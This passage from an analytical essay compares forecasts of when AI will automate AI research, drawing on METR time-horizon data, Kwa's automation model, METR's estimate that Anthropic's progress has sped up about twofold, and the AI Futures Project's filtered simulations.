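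They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its base capability multiplied by a factor for reasoning. Reasoning here means working through a problem step by step, which OpenAI began training its models to do with o1 in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. The model's horizons are similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off.

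They support this with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, each starting after the previous one. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing once the last one has. On a graph it can look like one long exponential. If they are right, we can't tell from the smooth trend in METR's data whether another technology will arrive to continue it.

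They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. In the abstract, however, they go further and claim that the data don't support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

Later models have gone far above the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. METR put the horizon of o3, released seven weeks before that point, at 110 minutes, so the fitted curve must level off at roughly four hours. For comparison, the last column below extends METR's original doubling time of 207 days from o3:

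| Model | Measured horizon | Sigmoid | 207-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | under 4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | under 4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | about 4 hours | 10 hours |

Even the lower end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the sigmoid's ceiling. METR has since changed its set of tasks, which could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a factor of ten. The sigmoid shows the low-ceiling bias that Modis warned about. METR's exponential was also too low, by a factor of about four for Astra. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that the forecasts were fragile but wrong about the direction of the error.

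The two-part model is harder to refute. Its forecast for the first half of 2026 was close to METR's exponential, so it was also too low, but its supporters can say that another technology has arrived. In the theorem's simplified version, growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down, but the actual doubling time fell from 207 days to about 3.6 months. Explaining that requires at least one new component steep enough to speed up overall growth.

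Like Ge and colleagues, Kwa attributes past growth to a succession of technologies. In the METR note, he lists what companies have already scaled up: training on text, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and computing power used while answering. He thinks one or two more such technologies could keep progress going. Ge and colleagues disagree with him about whether to expect the next one, and fitting curves to past horizons cannot settle that. The record since 2025 favours Kwa's view. Even *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's chart and refits its data with different statistical models, describes the horizons as compelling evidence of very quick progress "in a certain sense".

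### Adding bottlenecks to Kwa's model

The equation for research may have the wrong form too. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function, a shortage of chips never caps research, but many economists would expect such a bottleneck. The usual way to model one is a function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is labour, C is computing power, and ρ is the substitution parameter. If ρ is negative and C stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output stays below (½)^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a ρ of −0.2, for which the limit is 32. Without more chips, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would then speed up research at most 32-fold. With the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.15 and the same equal weights, the limit would be about 100.

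basil.halperin, a commenter who writes mostly about economics, tried this in Kwa's model. He replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with the more general one and considered the extreme case in which research depends only on the scarcer input. He had expected this to be crucial, as he says most economists would, but it delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years.

The effect is small because the two inputs grow at similar rates in Kwa's model, which is also why labour's share matters little. If only computing power counted, research output on the central path would be about 160 times its January 2026 level by early 2033, instead of 200 times. That would delay 99% automation by about two months, assuming the two inputs were in balance at the start. The two-year figure must come from less favourable settings, which the comment doesn't include.

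In a more drastic test, he made software so hard to improve that it stopped improving. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045 (Kwa's central values give about 2050). The equation for research is irrelevant in this test, because labour and computing power no longer produce better software. Effective compute rises only because companies keep buying chips, and the logistic curve converts that rise into automation. He concluded that the forecast depends mostly on the shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in computing power, and said he didn't know how to judge whether that shape was plausible.

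Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. The test seems to me the most informative anyone has run on the model, because it shows how little of the result comes from the part that looks most like economics. If effective compute grows without limit, any model with a ceiling of 100% will eventually predict 99% automation, but the same model with a ceiling of 95% never will, however fast software improves.

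### The missing input

Another reader of Kwa's post was uneasy that his model, like many others, has no term for data. AI learns from examples such as human-written text, records of how people did a job, and tasks whose answers can be checked. If suitable examples run short, more researchers and more chips may not help much.

The reader anticipated the reply that computing power can produce data. A company can have AI propose thousands of changes to an algorithm, run experiments to see which work, and train the next AI on the results. This works well when a computer can score the outcome. The reader still worried that evaluations usually depend at some point on real tasks, or on substitutes that someone designed after learning what real tasks are like.

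The objection is strongest for the last few per cent of research to be automated. An AI can practise speeding up a piece of code millions of times, but a company completes few year-long research projects, and it may take years to find out whether choosing one was wise. METR's recent experiments fit this pattern, since the models did well on tasks with clear answers but produced no useful designs for new AI evaluations.

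A forecast that leaves out data isn't necessarily too early, because the slopes that forecasters measure already reflect the data companies had at the time. The straight-line forecast will be too early if the supply of useful data grows more slowly from now on, or if the remaining tasks need kinds of data that are harder to get. If this halves the speed at which AI masters the last tenth of the work, Kwa's central slope drops from 0.9 logits a year to 0.45 once automation reaches 90%, and the date for 99% moves from September 2031 to May 2034. The true effect might be much larger or close to zero, and nobody can estimate it with a model that leaves out data. Lifland allowed for data shortages by adjusting his late dates himself, outside the AI Futures Model.

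### What slower growth in computing power does

Kwa claims that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress hits a wall. In the METR note, he describes a wall as growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030, nobody finding a better design for AI systems, and companies running out of useful new ways to spend money on them.

His own equations show that slower growth in chips could be enough by itself. The dates below use his central values and keep his assumptions about hiring, but change how fast computing power grows from the start of 2029:

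| Growth in computing power from 2029 | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Kwa's path, starting at 2x a year | early 2033 |
| 1.5x a year | late 2034 |
| 1.25x a year | early 2038 |
| None | mid-2070s |

If computing power stops growing, the full equations give a date four decades later than the straight line did, because chips are also the main input to software research. Once the number of chips is fixed, software growth falls from 4.3x a year at the end of 2028 to 1.8x by the start of 2031, and it keeps falling because each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI still reaches 95% automation around the end of 2032, but going from 95% to 99% takes more than forty years.

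A date in the 2070s is too speculative to take literally, because it depends on hiring growing 10% a year for half a century. But it shows that the bottleneck test gave a reassuring result only because computing power kept growing. If the number of chips stops growing and research depends only on the scarcer input, 99% automation doesn't arrive this century.

The length of the delay also depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 105%, freezing computing power at the start of 2029 delays 99% automation only from early 2030 to the autumn of 2031, because AI is already at 92% when the freeze begins and has no long, slow stretch left before 99%. Under the other ceiling, the same freeze causes a delay of more than forty years, and we can't tell from today's measurements of automation which ceiling is right.

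## Testing a forecast against new evidence

Forecasters usually test a model with a backtest, in which they run it on data from before some past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. Kwa would have liked to do this with data from before 2026, but he writes in the METR note that it probably isn't feasible. His model mainly describes what happens as AI automates AI research, and AI automated very little of it before 2025.

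In Kwa's equations, if AI did 5% of the research in 2024, each task left to people got 5% more labour. With his central value of 0.21 for the exponent on labour, research ran about 1% faster than it would have without AI. Nobody can measure research output that precisely, so a model with no feedback, or with feedback three times as strong, would fit the history just as well.

A backtest of the automation curve alone may still be possible. Kwa suggests having older models attempt the work that people now give to newer ones. A company could take a thousand tasks that its researchers delegated this autumn and run the best models of early 2025, late 2025 and mid-2026 on all of them. This would give several points on the curve, all measured on the same mix of tasks, unlike OpenAI's success rates. The test would miss the tasks that researchers never delegate.

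Nobody has published such a test. The best check so far has been to wait for new evidence, such as METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic's progress had become.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding the company up.

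Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

The estimate depends on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three internal models whose training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Anthropic's 1.7x covers all causes of faster progress, whereas the AI Futures Project's estimate, discussed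 below and coincidentally also 1.7x, covers only the part that AI caused.

Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1x and 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, so that part of the apparent acceleration would be an error in the baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the figure for all developers misleading.

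Which models are included can affect any test for a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four versions of the data for each capability measure. One keeps only models that beat every earlier release. Another keeps the numbered mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. If progress seems to accelerate under only one choice of models, that choice probably explains the apparent speed-up.

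METR's overall judgement is less precise than its confidence interval. Most project staff think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. They say 2x could be too high because the index consists of tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were.

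### A burst or a trend?

Benchmark growth can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, Todd considered several explanations for Anthropic's recent jump and thought a feedback loop was not among the most likely. Another possibility was that Anthropic had built a much bigger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. An increase that large brings forward progress that would have come later, and the company can't repeat it every few months.

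METR's evidence counts against this explanation, although it doesn't rule it out for late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but says the later internal models make that reading untenable. He is right that progress should have returned to the old rate after a one-off jump, and according to METR's figures it didn't. Still, three models over four months provide few points for estimating a new trend.

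METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% figure is a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and METR calls it very uncertain.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that these figures imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. Two calculations give the same rounded result. Progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, an excess of 0.9. If the causes add together, AI contributes four fifths of that excess, or 0.72, and would alone raise the rate to 1.72x. If the causes multiply each other's effects, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67x. If AI were responsible for only half of the excess, the additive calculation would give 1.45x.

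### How surprising was 1.7x?

In August, the AI Futures Project said better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in its forecasts. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x or more in November 2026. They calculate that progress is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had come to regard as too fast.

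Kwa's model does no better. His central values put automation at about 57% in mid-November, which converts to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.26x under the same rules. An acceleration of 1.7x corresponds to about 85% automation.

A forecaster who trusts METR's figure can restart Kwa's line from the new level. The table does this for several readings of the evidence. It attributes 80% of the excess to AI each time and keeps his slope of 0.9 logits a year:

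| Overall acceleration, all causes | AI-driven part | Automation fraction, November 2026 | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.24x | 54% | October 2031 |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.32x | 64% | May 2031 |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 1.7x | 85% | January 2030 |
| 3x (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.6x | 97% | February 2028 |

The straight line originally gave a date of September 2031. METR's range of unsurprising values is therefore consistent with Kwa's forecast being almost exactly on schedule or more than three years too late.

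The conversion adds its own uncertainty. Kwa's equation for research gives labour an exponent of 0.21, so AI would have to do 92% of the work to make software improve 1.7 times as fast. Either automation had gone even further than the table suggests, or extra labour helps research more than Kwa assumed.

Changing only the starting level also leaves out what the observation implies about the slope. If AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, as Lifland and colleagues assume in one version of their update, automation was at about 48% then. Going from 48% to 85% in six months is a gain of 1.8 logits, or 3.7 logits a year. At that rate, automation reaches 99% in August 2027. Most of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from whether the acceleration built up quickly over the summer or was already well under way in the spring.

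### Keeping only the runs that fit

A model with 33 parameters can't be restarted so easily, because many combinations of parameters could produce the same level of acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore filtered their simulations. Filtering has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.
2. Discard every run that doesn't match the observation, here an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026.
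3. Read the median and percentiles from the runs that remain.

This is a rough form of Bayesian updating. The more often a combination of parameters leads to 1.7x, the more of its original weight it keeps, and combinations that never do are eliminated. The forecaster doesn't have to decide which parameter was wrong, because the values that the surviving runs have in common indicate which parameters were off under the model.

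In the surviving runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, only three months after the observation. The same group had put that milestone around the end of 2028 in Kokotajlo's August forecast. AI in these runs usually has good research taste already, and the median date for matching the taste of a median human researcher is September 2026. It then needs little further improvement to reach the milestone, and automation speeds up that improvement.

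Lifland and colleagues then added the condition that the acceleration was 1.2x in May, and the dates moved later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in half a year is fast, but most runs that reach 1.7x in November start from a lower level in May and climb even faster. The extra condition removes those runs.

Two invented runs show the effect. Both assume that AI's contribution, the acceleration minus 1, grows exponentially, and both reach an acceleration of 1.7x in November. The first run starts at 1.1x in May, so its contribution grows sevenfold by November, doubling every 2.1 months, and the acceleration reaches 4x about four and a half months later. The second starts at 1.2x in May, so its contribution grows 3.5-fold, doubling every 3.3 months, and the acceleration takes seven months after November to reach 4x. Both runs pass the November test, but only the slower one passes the May test.

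### The simple extrapolations

The group also tried several methods that don't use the full model, partly as a check on it. Their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher are:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how automated its research is | late 2027 |
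| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November | February 2027 |

The taste extrapolation gives two dates because one version allows for uncertain parameters and the other doesn't. The extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further boost from automation, and that pace is fast enough to reach the milestone in 2027.

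Each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have raised research uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did, and the group's index-based method extends the growth of that factor in a straight line. This gives a date of December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, all of the speed-up must have happened within twelve months, and the method gives July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, so the Superhuman AI Researcher would have to come before that.

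Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. The taste extrapolation relies on METR's estimate of the recent rate of progress, and the group used the filtered model to judge which parameter settings for the extrapolation were plausible. The labour extrapolation and one version of the index method both rely on staff reports that METR considers very weak evidence. If Anthropic's benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The agreement among the dates is therefore better evidence about how to extend the data than about whether the data are accurate.

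The authors all think 2027 is the likely year. They acknowledge that their hurried modelling may contain errors, but think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

### What filtering can't repair

Filtering works well when many runs match the observation, but here very few do. Out of 1,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 40 would reach 1.7x by November, and fewer still would land close to it. If 20 remained, the 10th percentile would depend on two of them. More runs would solve this problem, but not the others.

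Filtering can only select among explanations already in the model. If the real cause of the acceleration is missing, the surviving runs reach 1.7x for some other reason, and their later course may be wrong. The research taste in those runs may be an example. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of the designs was useful.

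None of this proves that AI lacks a median researcher's research taste, since the internal models may be better than those METR tested, and median researchers don't make the most important contributions either. But if AI is speeding up Anthropic mostly by writing code and running experiments that people chose, the surviving runs start too close to full automation, and February 2027 would be too early even if the 1.7x figure is exactly right.

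Filtering also assumes that the model is right, so it gives no weight to other methods. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure in August that the model was roughly right, and thought that if it was wrong, an acceleration of 1.7x or more had a 30% chance. If the acceleration turns out to be that high, Bayes' rule lowers the 90% to about 55%, and the forecaster should give nearly half of the weight to other methods.

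Kwa's model is an extreme case of this problem. A run with every parameter at its fastest limit barely reaches 85% automation by mid-November, and the triangular distributions rarely produce a value near the limit for even one parameter. Filtering the runs for 1.7x would therefore leave almost none to analyse. Anyone who wanted to keep using the model would first have to widen its parameter ranges, and the new dates would depend on the ranges they chose.

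Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model, considering both different parameter values and structural changes. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The model failed its first serious test, and until they can explain why, their filtered dates describe what it would predict if it had happened to pass.

### Should the observation be taken at face value?

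A filter set at 1.7x rules out a true figure of 1.3x. If a measurement is noisy and the earlier forecast made it very unlikely, the best estimate normally lies between the measurement and the forecast.

We can roughly estimate how far METR's evidence should move the August forecast by assuming that the forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.25x and with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x. We also treat METR's range of 1.3x to 3x as an 80% interval and attribute four fifths of the excess over 1x to AI. Weighting the forecast and the measurement by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 1.4x. If the forecaster decides that the August forecast was overconfident and doubles its width, the estimate rises to 1.5x. The centre of 1.25x is invented, but any centre well below 1.7x has a similar effect.

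The reply is that outsiders' August forecasts deserve little weight, because even in August the outsiders didn't know what was happening inside the company. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2x, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

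This is a good reason to trust the November figure more, but it weakens the case for the earliest dates. If the acceleration was already close to 2x in August, the AI Futures Project was mainly wrong about the level at the time, and less so about the growth since. As with Kwa's straight line, an error in the level usually moves a distant date less than an error in the growth rate does. Zvi similarly notes that Greenblatt was surprised, having expected an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and argues that people inside the companies had been saying for months that things were moving faster.

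METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A forecaster who filters on a 1.7x speed-up is therefore relying on a small team's opinion, however well informed, and can't check whether the same evidence would support 1.4x.

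### Which observations would move the dates most

The next reading of the same quantity would be the most useful, especially if METR measured it in the same way. Three versions of Kwa's straight line, all compatible with some of the present evidence, predict different AI-driven accelerations by May 2027:

| Level in November 2026 | Slope, logits a year | AI-driven acceleration, May 2027 | 99% automation |
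|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 3.7 | 2.7x | August 2027 |
| 1.7x | 0.9 | 1.9x | January 2030 |
| 1.32x | 0.9 | 1.4x | May 2031 |

A reading near 2.7x would make dates in the 2030s very hard to defend, and one near 1.4x would do the same for dates in 2027. It would be difficult to distinguish 1.9x from 2.7x, because METR's current confidence interval is wider than that gap and the benchmark trend takes months to show a change. METR could narrow the interval by dating the acceleration more precisely. Anthropic's internal scores from the spring and summer of 2026, which already exist, would show whether the level in May really was 1.2x.

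METR may be able to publish more next time. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Outsiders will learn less if the redacted details include the causes of the speed-up.

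Evidence from outside the AI companies would help show whether benchmark gains carry over to real discoveries. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. The records of better algorithms are especially relevant because much of AI research consists of finding them. But these records appear late, since companies keep their best algorithms secret.

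A direct test of research taste could be quicker. Anthropic could give its best internal AI model and a group of its researchers the same results and compute budget, have each choose the next experiments, and compare what they learn. If the AI clearly did worse than a median researcher, most of the runs behind the February 2027 median would be wrong about its current research taste, whatever the benchmarks show. If it did as well, the filtered forecasting model would have passed a test that wasn't used to build it.

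The filtered forecast can also be tested early. In half of the surviving runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of February 2027. If Anthropic still depends on its human researchers that summer, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecaster should stop relying on the filter before concluding that METR's measurement was wrong. An acceleration of 1.7x is compatible with much later dates, and the three-month wait comes only from the model.
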